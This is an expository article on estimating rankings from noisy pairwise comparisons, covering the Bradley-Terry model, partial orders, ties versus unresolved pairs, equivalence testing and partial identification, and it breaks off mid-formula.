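# Rankings from noisy pairwise comparisons: partial orders, ties and unresolved pairs

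## Pairwise comparisons and the orders they can support

A pairwise comparison is a contest or judgement that puts one of two items ahead of the other, such as when one chess player beats another, a taster prefers one roast to another, or a reader prefers one chatbot's answer to another's. Ranking from pairwise comparisons means using many such results to put all the items in order. The results are noisy, because strong players sometimes lose and tasters disagree, so the order is an estimate. Some parts of it may be based on far better evidence than others, but an ordinary ranked list doesn't show which.

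Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, worked out the standard model for pairwise comparisons in the late 1920s and applied it to chess tournaments. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list later uses in journal citations, college sports, animal behaviour, wine tasting, university rankings and educational assessment. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds beverages, travel packages and large language models, which the public website Chatbot Arena ranks from people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers. Comparing two things at a time suits cases where no measuring scale exists. The statistician Ralph Bradley, who came to the subject through taste and smell tests, explains in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that people judge tastes and smells more easily when they face only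 a few samples at once and their senses have less chance to tire.

### From wins to scores

The simplest score is the win share, the number of comparisons an item wins divided by the number it takes part in. This works well if every pair is compared equally often, but otherwise it can mislead, since an item compared mostly with weak ones will look better than it is.

The usual remedy is to suppose that each item has a hidden ("latent") score on a single scale, and that the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 rediscovery of Zermelo's idea, the chance that item i beats item j is

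P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

where s_i and s_j are the two scores. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the higher item about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and analysts usually fix the average score at zero.

The same model is easier to reason with when written in terms of π_i = exp(s_i), which Zermelo called the "playing strength" of i. The chance that i beats j is then π_i / (π_i + π_j), and the odds are the ratio of the two strengths. Odds therefore multiply along a chain, so if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Hamilton and his co-authors reproduce a 1955 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model. An older alternative,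 which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, uses the normal distribution where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, and in practice the two give very similar fits.

The multiplication rule is a substantive assumption. Ten items form 45 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own winning probability, but the model calculates all 45 from nine free scores. It cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Bradley reports that in his experience with food and consumer tests the model usually fitted well. When it fitted poorly, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges were perhaps responding to that.

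To estimate the scores, analysts look for the values that make the observed results most probable. At those values each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. No closed formula gives the answer, but Zermelo found a procedure that reaches it. Start with any positive strengths and replace each in turn by

(total wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of n_ij / (π_i + π_j))

where n_ij is the number of times i and j have met, and repeat until the values settle. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the step so that it reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. Finite scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. An unbeaten player breaks the chain, and the best-fitting score for that player is infinite. One common repair credits every item with two imaginary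 games against an average opponent, one won and one lost.

### Sorting always produces an order

The last step is to sort the items by estimated score. An item's rank is one plus the number of items with higher scores. If all the scores differ, sorting produces a complete order, with every item above or below every other, whether there are ten comparisons or ten million. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, point out that two items could in principle receive identical scores, but that this rarely happens numerically.

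A small experiment in Bradley's survey shows how little evidence a full order can need. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times apiece, which makes 30 judgements in all. The three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of them. The fitted strengths, scaled to add up to one, are 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, and sorting puts the second diet first, the third diet second and the first diet last. Yet a test of whether the pooled judgements show any preference at all gives a chi-square statistic of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom. Tasters with no preference whatever would produce a spread at least that large more than half the time. Two reversed judgements between the second and third diets would have swapped the top two places. The pooled order also hides a disagreement, since one taster put the first diet last and the other put it first. (The first taster's results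 do contain one of the rare exact ties: two diets with seven wins each and the same fitted strength. In a design this small and this balanced, such things can happen.)

Parts of larger data sets have the same problem. Bradley also analyses a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The evidence that tasters had preferences is overwhelming, with a chi-square of 103 on three degrees of freedom. The fitted strengths are 0.52 for the second version, 0.23 for the third, 0.14 for the fourth and 0.11 for the first. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth. The model ranks the third higher because of how each fared against the other two versions. This is legitimate indirect evidence, but by Bradley's variance estimates the gap between the two strengths is only about one and a half standard errors. A sorted list would not distinguish this gap from the much larger one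 between the top two versions.

Part of the difficulty is that a tiny change in an estimated score, which usually leaves the ranking unchanged, can sometimes move an item one or more places. Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, make this point about AI leaderboards, which people use to choose models even though the published positions usually come from sorting point estimates. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) notes that such a leaderboard cannot by itself show whether an apparent difference between two models is statistically significant. When the data do not support a strict order, Menendez et al. return a partial order.

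### Kinds of order

A *strict total order* places every item above or below every other, with no ties. Sorting produces an order of this kind. Three items have six possible strict total orders, such as "A above B above C".

A *ranking with ties*, which mathematicians call a weak order, is a sequence of groups. Items in the same group are equal, and every item in a higher group is above every item in a lower one. For example, A and B might be equal and both above C. In any such ranking, if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

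A *partial order* need not rank every pair of items. The relation "above" must be transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. It also cannot contain a cycle, such as A above B and B above A. For example, "A is above B, and A is above C" fully describes a partial order on three items, with B and C left unordered. They may be unordered because the evidence is too thin to separate them, whereas calling them tied would be a positive claim that they are equal.

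A *compatible order*, or linear extension, is a strict total order that keeps every comparison in a given partial order and also orders the remaining pairs. The partial order just described has two compatible orders, ABC and ACB. The only order compatible with a strict total order is itself. If the partial order contains no comparisons, all six orders of A, B and C are compatible with it.

A *Hasse diagram* is the usual way to draw a partial order. Each item is a point, higher-ranked items sit higher on the page, and a line joins two items when one ranks above the other with no item between them. "A above B above C" becomes a vertical chain, with no line from A to C because transitivity implies that A is above C. "A above B, and A above C" has A at the top, with lines down to B and C. "A and B equal, both above C" has A and B side by side, with a line from each down to C. A plain Hasse diagram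 has no mark for equality, so a reader needs a note to tell a tie from a missing comparison.

Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011) arrange these definitions from most to least restrictive in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*. Every strict total order is a ranking with ties that happens to have none, and every ranking with ties is a partial order if we keep only which items it places above which. Three items have 6 strict total orders, 13 rankings with ties and 19 partial orders. In each of the six partial orders that no ranking with ties can match, one item is above another and the third has no order with either. Partial orders of this form turn up readily in noisy data.

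In this literature, "partial ranking" very often means a ranking with ties, although it sounds like another name for a partial order. Brandenburg and his co-authors give it as a synonym for a ranking with ties. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley note that the phrase can refer either to rankings where only some of the items are fully ordered or to rankings where some items are tied, and they use it in the second sense. It helps to check which sense a writer intends, because a tie is a conclusion about how two items compare, whereas a partial order can leave that comparison unresolved.

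### Three items and 300 comparisons

An invented data set shows how the form with the stray third item arises. Judges compare each pair of three items, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B 56 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 70 times.

The usual procedure produces a complete order from these results. A wins 126 of its 200 comparisons (63%), B wins 104 (52%) and C wins 70 (35%). Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives scores of about 0.36, 0.06 and −0.41 for A, B and C. Every pair was compared equally often, so the win shares and fitted scores must give the same order, which is A, then B, then C.

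We can check how much of that order the evidence supports by asking, for each pair separately, how surprising the result would be if the two items were evenly matched. In 100 contests between evenly matched items, each item wins 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and 50.

| Pair | Result | z-score | Above 2.39? |
|---|---|---|---|
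| A and B | A wins 56 of 100 | 1.2 | No |
| B and C | B wins 60 of 100 | 2.0 | No |
| A and C | A wins 70 of 100 | 4.0 | Yes |

For a single two-sided test at the 5% level, the threshold is 1.96, and the result for B and C would just exceed it. But there are three tests here, and if all three items were equal, testing each pair at 5% could raise the chance of at least one false claim (the familywise error rate) to nearly 15%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest of several methods for controlling this rate, divides the 5% equally among the three tests. This raises the threshold for each test to about 2.39, and only the result for "A above C" exceeds it.

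These are direct tests, which judge each pair only on its own 100 comparisons. An analyst willing to trust the Bradley-Terry model could resolve one more pair. Under the model, the results of A against B and of A against C also carry information about B against C, and the gap between B and C comes to about 2.8 standard errors, which passes the threshold. The gap between A and B rises only to about 1.8 and stays below it. The model fits all three results well, so using it is not unreasonable, but the claim about B and C then depends on the assumption that odds multiply. The direct tests assume only that comparisons are independent and that the chance of winning is fixed for each pair, and under those assumptions the data support an order for one of the three pairs.

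The partial order they leave is easy to draw. A sits above C with a line between them, and B is a separate point off to the side, joined to neither. Three strict orders are compatible with it:

- ABC
- BAC
- ACB

The other three orders, BCA, CAB and CBA, all put C above A, and the data rule them out at the stated error level. A is therefore first or second, and C is second or third. B can be in any position, even though judges compared it 200 times, as often as A or C.

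Sorting would have put B second. B cannot be equal to both A and C, because A would then have to equal C. Leaving B off the list would discard 200 comparisons, and someone who has to choose one item today may still want to know whether B is a candidate. The question of what an analyst should report about B remains open.

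## Ties, indifference, incomparability and lack of evidence

The results for A, B and C establish no order between A and B, or between B and C. There are four possible explanations for each unordered pair. The two items may be exactly equal, which is a tie. They may differ by too little for anyone to notice or care about. Their merits may be so unlike that no order between them exists. Or one may be better, and the comparisons so far may be too few or too noisy to show which. A leaderboard that prints both items at the same position looks the same in all four cases, though someone choosing between the items might flip a coin in one and collect more data in another.

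| State | What is true of the two items | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | They have the same score | Improve one slightly; it should now be ahead |
| Negligible difference | Their scores differ by less than some margin | Fix the margin in advance, then check whether the data rule out anything larger |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, and they are not equal | Give the judge full information, then improve one slightly; neither step should produce an order |
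| Undetected order | One is better | Collect more comparisons; an order should emerge as the margin of error shrinks |

The tests for a negligible difference and an undetected order need only noisy results. The other two tests are closer to thought experiments, because they need a judge who can assess a slight improvement without error. An even split of votes can't replace that judge, because people who have to pick one of two items will split about evenly if they see no difference and guess, or if half firmly prefer one item and half firmly prefer the other.

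### Small steps that add up

The standard economic account of preference treats indifference as transitive, like equality in a ranking with ties, so all items fall into classes of equally good items. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, by the mathematical psychologist Luce (1956), objects that this requires people to tell apart any two levels of satisfaction, however close. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces Luce's main example and credits the economist W. E. Armstrong with making the point in 1939.

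In the example, a coffee drinker prefers a cup with one cube of sugar to a cup with five. There are 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400, and cup i contains (1 + i/100) cubes of sugar, so each cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400. But the drinker prefers cup 0, which has one cube, to cup 400, which has five.

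A defender of transitivity could answer that the drinker enjoys cup 1 very slightly less than cup 0 without noticing, which may well be true. Equality of the underlying enjoyment would then be transitive, as equality of numbers always is. But the drinker's own verdicts of "no difference" would still not be transitive, and in most rankings the analyst has only the verdicts.

### Semiorders and interval orders

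Psychologists call the smallest increase that a person will notice, with some stated probability, the just-noticeable difference. Luce built it into the definition of an order. Give every item x a score u(x), choose a fixed margin δ, and put one item above another only if its score is higher by more than the margin:

x is above y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

Such a relation is a *semiorder*. If δ were zero, it would be an ordinary ranking with ties. When δ is positive, two items can each be within δ of a third but not of each other, as in the coffee example.

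Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for a finite set of items, one can recognise a semiorder without knowing any scores by checking that two patterns never occur. The first is a pair of separate chains, with w above x and y above z but no order between the chains. This is impossible in a semiorder because the gaps from w to x and from y to z add up to more than 2δ. The gaps from w to z and from y to x have the same sum, so at least one of them must exceed δ. The second pattern is a chain of three, w above x above y, with a fourth item that has no order with any of them. This is impossible because w and y are more than 2δ apart, so no item can be within δ of both.

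The partial order on A, B and C, which places A above C and leaves B unordered relative to both, passes this check. The gaps between the fitted scores are 0.30 from A to B, 0.47 from B to C and 0.77 from A to C, so any margin between 0.47 and 0.77 reproduces the order that the direct tests supported.

Proportional margins give a semiorder, just as fixed margins do. They may also be more realistic, since just-noticeable differences usually grow with the quantity being judged. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* cites Weber's law of 1834, by which the noticeable increase is proportional to the starting level. If people notice an increase only when it exceeds 2%, then y is noticeably greater than x when y > 1.02x. This is the same as log y > log x + log 1.02, so the margin is constant on a logarithmic scale.

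In an *interval order*, the margin can vary from item to item. Each item has a lower and an upper value, and one item is above another only if its whole interval is higher. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) uses interval orders to model people who cannot rank all their options. A person prefers x to y if the lower utility of x exceeds the upper utility of y. If the intervals are identical, the person is indifferent. If they overlap without being identical, the person cannot compare the two.

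Interval orders allow a chain of three items alongside a fourth that is unordered relative to all of them. Suppose three established players have scores of 3, 2 and 1, each uncertain by 0.2 either way, and a newcomer who has played only a few games has a score of 2, uncertain by 1.5. The established players form a chain because their intervals do not overlap. The newcomer's interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and overlaps all of theirs, so the newcomer cannot be ranked above or below any of them. A semiorder cannot describe this because it uses the same margin for every player, and a margin wide enough to leave the newcomer unordered would also leave some of the established players unordered relative to each other.

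Even with individual margins, there still cannot be two separate chains with no comparisons between them. Suppose the interval of w lies wholly above that of x, and the interval of y wholly above that of z. Then whichever of w and y has the higher lower end is also above the bottom item of the other chain. Real data can still have this shape, for example when two leagues never play each other and each has a clear winner and a clear loser, but there is no evidence about how the leagues compare. A general partial order can represent such data, unlike intervals on one common scale.

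### Why "not significantly different" is not a tie

A person comparing stones by hand can miss part of a true order that certainly exists. *Pairwise Comparisons, Incomparability and Partial Orders* (Janicki, 2007) reports an experiment in which a blindfolded person held one stone in each hand and either judged the two equal in weight or graded the difference in one of four degrees. The published run used eight stones, which make 28 pairs. The person repeated two comparisons that clashed with the rest, and the final set had seven verdicts of "equal". Weighing the stones afterwards showed that these were exactly the seven pairs of stones next to each other in the true order. If all seven verdicts had been correct, all eight stones would have weighed the same, but the person had put the heaviest and the lightest in the most extreme grade of difference.

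Janicki then recovered the true order from the judgements alone by taking the number of stones judged lighter than each stone, subtracting the number judged heavier, and sorting by the result. This works because stones that feel equal to each other can compare differently with a third. The heaviest and second-heaviest stones felt equal, but only the heaviest felt heavier than the third-heaviest. If the margin δ is fixed, the heaviest stone is more than δ above the third and the second is at most δ above it, so the heaviest must outweigh the second. Janicki therefore counts two items as indifferent only if they have the same relation to every other item, and by that standard none of the seven pairs was a tie.

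"Not significantly different" is not transitive, for the same reason that "tastes the same" is not. B may not differ significantly from A or from C even though A is significantly above C, and in that case B cannot be tied with both. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, but the margin of error is roughly the same for each pair, so two gaps that are too small to detect can add up to one that is easy to detect.

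The reasoning that recovered the order of the stones does not carry over directly to significance tests. A is significantly above C and B is not, which would prove that A is above B if there were a sharp margin of perception. But a significance threshold does not limit how large a difference can be. B's 60 wins in 100 against C fell short of the threshold, yet B could still be further above C than A is. Direct comparisons of A and B split 56 to 44, and evenly matched items would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

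### The small-improvement argument

The discussion so far has assumed that a true order exists, even if nobody can detect it. Some philosophers argue that certain pairs have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the best-known example, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, say with a higher salary, would be better than the musical one. That doesn't seem right, so the two careers are not equally good.

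The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument and stated it in general form. Here L stands for the legal career, L+ for its improved version and M for the musical career.

1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.

It follows that L is not better than M, not worse and not equally good. The step to "not equally good" relies on a rule that few people reject, that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. Luce presented an earlier version of the argument in the theory of preference in 1958 and attributed it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

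Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can know the first and third premises. Suppose, for illustration, that the musical career (M) is worth 100, the legal career (L) 98 and the improved legal career (L+) 99. Someone who could judge these values only to within five points would find neither L nor L+ better or worse than M. All three premises would look true to that person, although the first is false. The argument requires that L is not worse than M, which does not follow from being unable to tell that L is worse.

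A related reply appeals to vagueness. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but some cases in between have no definite answer, even after someone counts the hairs. "Better career" may be vague in the same way, because nothing settles exactly how much artistic fulfilment should count against income. The legal career is better on some reasonable weightings and the musical career is better on others. Each weighting gives a complete ranking, so one of the three ordinary relations always holds, but no single relation holds on all of them. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish this sort of indeterminacy from real incomparability. If the careers are incomparable, it is false that the legal career is better, false that it is worse and false that the two are equal, whereas if the comparison is vague, each of these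 claims is neither true nor false.

The philosopher John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument depends on a controversial principle about comparatives, to which critics have found many counterexamples. Chang rejects the appeal to vagueness. She argues that one can settle a borderline case of "bald" by stipulating a number of hairs, but nobody facing Raz's choice would think that deciding how to use the word "better" settled it. This is a good objection to purely verbal vagueness, but it doesn't answer the reply from ignorance, since a stipulation would not supply a missing fact either.

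Chang accepts that none of the three ordinary relations holds in such cases, but argues that the items can still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and one small step up the series should not destroy comparability, so he is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. Luce's cups give a reason to doubt this argument, since they also form a series in which no single step matters but the whole series does. Other philosophers have also objected to it.

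The small-improvement test reliably shows that two items are not exactly equal, if one accepts its premises, but it cannot show which of the other three states they are in. If cup 1 gets another hundredth of a cube, the drinker still has no preference between it and cup 0. If A gets one more win over B, making 57 in 100, the pair is still unresolved, because A would need 62 wins to pass the threshold of 2.39. Neither result is evidence that the items are incomparable.

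### Gaps that information could fill

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two kinds of incompleteness. Incompleteness is *tentative* if more information or thought might still supply the missing comparison, and *assertive* if someone claims that the two items cannot be ranked even with further inquiry.

Gaps that come from sampling noise are tentative. If A's true chance of beating B is 56%, a little over 700 comparisons of that pair would give about an 80% chance of establishing the order at the threshold used for the original three tests. Raz's careers are a case of assertive incompleteness if the small-improvement argument succeeds, and otherwise a case of something weaker. Some gaps would remain after any number of further comparisons of the same kind, although a different kind of data or a stronger assumption might close them. Some philosophers hold that vague words have exact boundaries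 that nobody can discover. If they are right, an order between the two careers may exist and be permanently unknowable, so a gap that no information could close would not prove that there is no order.

Choices can sometimes reveal that people lack a complete ranking. Beresteanu and Rigotti look for something that changes how often people choose an option without affecting how good they think it is. People who can rank all the options will choose the same one regardless, so if the share choosing each option changes, some people must have been unable to rank them. Their data come from one county's votes in two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. The order of the candidates' names varied by precinct, and the ballot did not list their parties. More than 20% of those who turned out left these races blank. Name order had a noticeable but small effect on the estimates.

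Exactly indifferent voters might also favour the first name, and the test excludes them only by the usual assumption that exact indifference has probability zero. The test also does not separate Sen's two kinds of incompleteness. Many voters probably knew little about the judges, and an hour's reading might have given them a preference.

### What evidence for a tie looks like

Lakens (2017) observes that researchers often conclude that an effect is absent because a test for it was not significant. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) explain in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* that such a result is ambiguous, because it can come from a precise measurement of an effect near zero or an imprecise measurement of a large one. No finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an *equivalence test* can show that it is smaller than a given amount.

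The analyst first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. Two one-sided tests follow. One tries to rule out a true difference of −Δ or below, and the other a true difference of +Δ or above. In each, the test statistic is the distance from the observed difference to the limit, divided by the standard error:

t_lower = (difference + Δ) / standard error

t_upper = (difference − Δ) / standard error

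If both one-sided tests are significant at the 5% level, the analyst can call the items equivalent to within Δ. Equivalently, the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference must lie between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

The analyst has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any result would count as a tie if the margin could be widened afterwards. The margin should also be based on the decision at hand. Isager and Fitzgerald imagine a company testing a sales tactic across its branches, where a change of less than $10,000 a month in a branch's sales makes no practical difference. The company will ban the tactic if it lowers sales by more than that and require it if it raises sales by more. If the data show that the effect lies between these two limits, the result is a tie and branches may choose whether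 to use the tactic. If the data establish none of these, the company continues the experiment, so an inconclusive result leads to a different action from a tie.

Daniël Lakens gives an example of an inconclusive result in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. Researchers want to tire people out by having them carry heavy boxes, without changing their mood. They measure positive mood in 15 people who carried boxes and 15 who did not. The averages are 4.55 and 4.87, a difference of −0.32 with a standard error of about 0.39. An ordinary test finds no significant difference (t = −0.81, p = 0.42). If half a point is the smallest difference that matters, two further tests are needed to check whether the difference is negligible. The upper test gives t = (−0.32 − 0.5)/0.39, or about −2.08, with p = 0.02, and rules out an increase of half a point or more. The lower test gives t = (−0.32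 + 0.5)/0.39, or about 0.46, with p = 0.33, and does not rule out a fall of half a point or more. The 90% interval, from −0.99 to 0.35, includes both zero and falls nearly twice as large as the margin, so the data do not show that mood differed or that any difference was negligible.

With 200 people in each group and the same averages and spread, the interval would shrink to between −0.498 and −0.142. It would exclude zero and lie just inside the margin. A pair can therefore be both "significantly different" and "equivalent" when the difference is real but too small to matter.

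To apply the same method to B, suppose everyone agrees before any judging that a chance of winning between 40% and 60% is close enough to even. A won 56 of 100 comparisons with B, which gives a 90% interval from about 48% to 64%. The interval includes 50%, so A is not shown to be ahead, and it extends past 60%, so the two are not shown to be equivalent. B's lead over C was not significant after correction for three tests, and the 90% interval for B's chance of winning, about 52% to 68%, also extends past 60%. Both pairs should therefore be reported as unresolved, not tied. If A had won 56% of 1,000 comparisons with B, the interval would be about 53% to 59%, and A would be both detectably better than B and equivalent to it within the agreed margin.

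Even if equivalence tests succeeded for A against B and for B against C, they would not justify putting all three in one group of equals. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% chance of winning means odds of 1.5 to 1. If A had those odds against B, and B had them against C, each pair would be at the limit of the margin. A's odds against C would then be 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance of winning, which is outside the margin. Methods that sort items into groups of equals therefore need a further rule for deciding where one group ends and the next begins.

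## Partial identification of an order

The gaps in the order of A, B and C came from sampling noise, and enough further comparisons would close them. Other gaps would remain however many comparisons the judges made, because the results would fit several orders equally well.

Econometricians separate the two problems by imagining an unlimited sample. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, traces the idea to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who suggested in 1949 that analysts reason as if they knew the exact probability distribution of their observations. If analysts could answer a question with that knowledge, the only obstacle is sampling noise, which a larger sample reduces. If they still couldn't answer it, the obstacle is *identification*. More data of the same kind don't help, so the analyst needs a different kind of data or an assumption that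 connects the existing data to the question.

A quantity is *partially identified* when the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one, however large the sample. An order is partially identified when an unlimited sample would rule out some strict orders but leave more than one. According to Manski, researchers for most of the twentieth century treated identification as all or nothing, and added whatever assumptions they needed to reach a single answer.

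### Judges who do not answer

Suppose organisers ask a large random sample of judges whether they prefer A or B. Of those asked, 80% answer, and 60% of the answers favour A. The organisers want to know which item most judges prefer, including those who did not answer.

The judges who said they prefer A make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the total. If every silent judge prefers B, the true share for A is 48%. If every silent judge prefers A, it is 68%. With a response rate r and a share a for A among the answers, the bounds are

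r × a ≤ true share for A ≤ r × a + (1 − r)

The bounds are 1 − r apart, which is the fraction of judges who did not answer. Every value between the bounds is possible, so no other analysis of the same answers can narrow them.

Since 50% lies between 48% and 68%, the answers do not show which item the majority of all judges prefers. A larger sample would not change this. With 1,000 judges asked and 800 answers, the 95% margin of sampling error on the 60% figure is about 3.4 percentage points. With a million asked, it is about 0.1 points, but 200,000 judges do not answer and the bounds are still 20 points apart. A significance test on the 800 answers would give a z-score of 5.7 in favour of A, which is overwhelming evidence that most judges who answer prefer A, but does not establish what most of all judges prefer.

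When 80% of the judges answer and 70% of the answers favour A, between 56% and 76% of all judges favour A, so A is ahead whatever the remaining judges think. At this response rate, A needs more than 62.5% of the answers to be certain of a majority. If half the judges or fewer answer, even a unanimous result does not establish which item the majority prefers. Non-response of around 20% does occur, as with the blank ballots in the Ohio judicial races.

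Analysts usually assume that missing answers are *missing at random*, meaning that whether someone answers does not depend on what the answer would be. The judges who did not answer would then also split 60 to 40, and the true share would be exactly 60%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible except in an ideal randomised experiment. Judges might well skip a question because they find the two items hard to tell apart, in which case those who skipped it would split more evenly than those who answered.

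A much weaker assumption is enough to give A a majority here, namely that more than one in ten of the silent judges prefer it. The lower bound is 48%, and each tenth of the silent judges who prefer A adds two points. Many people would accept this assumption but not the assumption that the silent judges are just like the others. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

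Worst-case bounds show how much of a conclusion comes from the judges' answers and how much from assumptions about judges who gave none. Some statisticians have found such bounds too pessimistic to be worth reporting. William Cochran, who helped to propose a worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, thought by 1977 that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Judges who gave no answer are indeed unlikely to be unanimous, but a reader who finds the worst case absurd can specify a milder one.

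### Comparisons that never connect

An order can also stay open when everyone answers every question. Imagine that judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, for example because the two pairs belong to separate leagues. Unlimited data show that A is above B and that C is above D. Six strict orders are compatible with this:

- ABCD, ACBD and ACDB
- CDAB, CADB and CABD

A million more comparisons within the two pairs would still leave all six orders possible. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same number to the scores of A and B changes none of the predicted results, because neither is compared with an item from the other pair.

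Comparisons between the two leaders, A and C, would be more useful. If A is above C, then A is above everything and three orders remain, with B in any of the lower three places. If C is above A, three orders remain by the same reasoning. An analyst who trusts the Bradley-Terry model learns more from these comparisons, because the gap between A and C connects the two scales and so determines every other gap.

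This problem is different from a failure to compute the scores. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite Bradley-Terry estimates exist only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other, which is another form of the chain-of-wins requirement. The data on A, B, C and D fail this condition because neither pair has beaten the other. But data can also fail it when the order is clear. If A and B meet ten times and A wins every time, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. Evenly matched items would produce a clean sweep by either side in only one of 512 such series on average, so "A above B" is well supported even though the gap has no finite estimate.

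More data usually fix this second kind of failure. If B has a 10% chance of winning each contest, A has about a one-in-three chance of winning all of ten contests and about a one-in-38,000 chance of winning all of a hundred. The estimate is finite once B wins a contest. However, more contests between A and B can never show how either compares with C.

Adding imaginary games against an average opponent, the common repair when groups of competitors never meet, hides which parts of the order the data determine. Suppose A beats B in 80 of 100 contests, C beats D in 60 of 100, and neither A nor B ever plays C or D. With the imaginary games, the fitted scores are about 0.7 for A, 0.2 for C, −0.2 for D and −0.7 for B, which gives the complete order A, C, D, B. The order within each pair comes from the contests. The rest comes from the imaginary games, because adding them amounts to assuming that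 the two pairs are equally good on average. Software that applies the repair automatically does not warn users that the pairs never met.

### Majority cycles

In both of these situations an order may exist that the data do not fully determine. Sometimes the data are complete but no order exists. For example, if three equal groups of judges rank the items ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

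No strict order agrees with all three majorities here, even though every judge has a perfectly consistent ranking, every judge answers, and a large enough sample would measure each majority as precisely as anyone liked. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) uses the general rule that a strict order satisfying a list of required comparisons exists exactly when the list contains no cycle. A majority cycle therefore differs from a partially identified order, where several strict orders fit the facts.

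Each item wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. A reader would see a three-way tie, even though every pair has a 2-to-1 favourite. Further sampling helps only if the apparent cycle was due to noise. If the cycle is real, the analyst has to either ask a different question, such as which item the judges place highest on average (here they are equal), or report only the three majority preferences.

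### Ordering options that people did not try

Missing observations are unavoidable when the items to rank are treatments or policies, because each person's outcome is visible only under the treatment that person received. The bounds for silent judges apply here too. Suppose half of a group of patients received treatment A and 80% of them recovered, while the other half received B and 50% recovered. The recovery rate would have been between 40% and 90% if everyone had received A, and between 25% and 75% if everyone had received B.

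Without further assumptions, data like these cannot show that one of two treatments is better. The treatments could be equally good whatever the recovery rates, since each patient might have had the same outcome on either one. A's patients would then have done better only because they were healthier to begin with.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities with an *instrument*, something that changes which treatment people receive without affecting their outcomes in any other way, such as a lottery for places on a programme. In an example from Manski, the instrument is the clinician a patient happens to see. Data from three clinicians put the survival rate under some treatment between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the three sets of patients would respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The upper limit comes from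 the second clinician and the lower from the third, so the first clinician's range doesn't affect the result, even though it is the narrowest.

Han (2023), in *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering*, uses instruments to order whole treatment plans. In the main example, a policymaker decides whether to give disadvantaged people a high-school diploma and then whether to give them job training. The training decision may depend on whether they have found work in the meantime. The three yes-or-no decisions (the diploma, training for those in work, training for those out of work) give eight plans. A plan's value is the employment rate that would result if it applied to everyone. People partly choose their own schooling and training, so simply comparing those who had them with those who did not would mix the effects with differences in ability and personality. Possible instruments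 are the number of high schools in the area and a random offer of a training place.

Han's method imagines sorting the population into types. A type specifies which treatments a person would take up under each setting of the instruments, and whether the person would be employed after each sequence of treatments. Nobody can observe types directly. But the employment rate under any plan is the total share of the types who would be employed under it, so it is a sum of type shares. In symbols,

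W_k = A_k q

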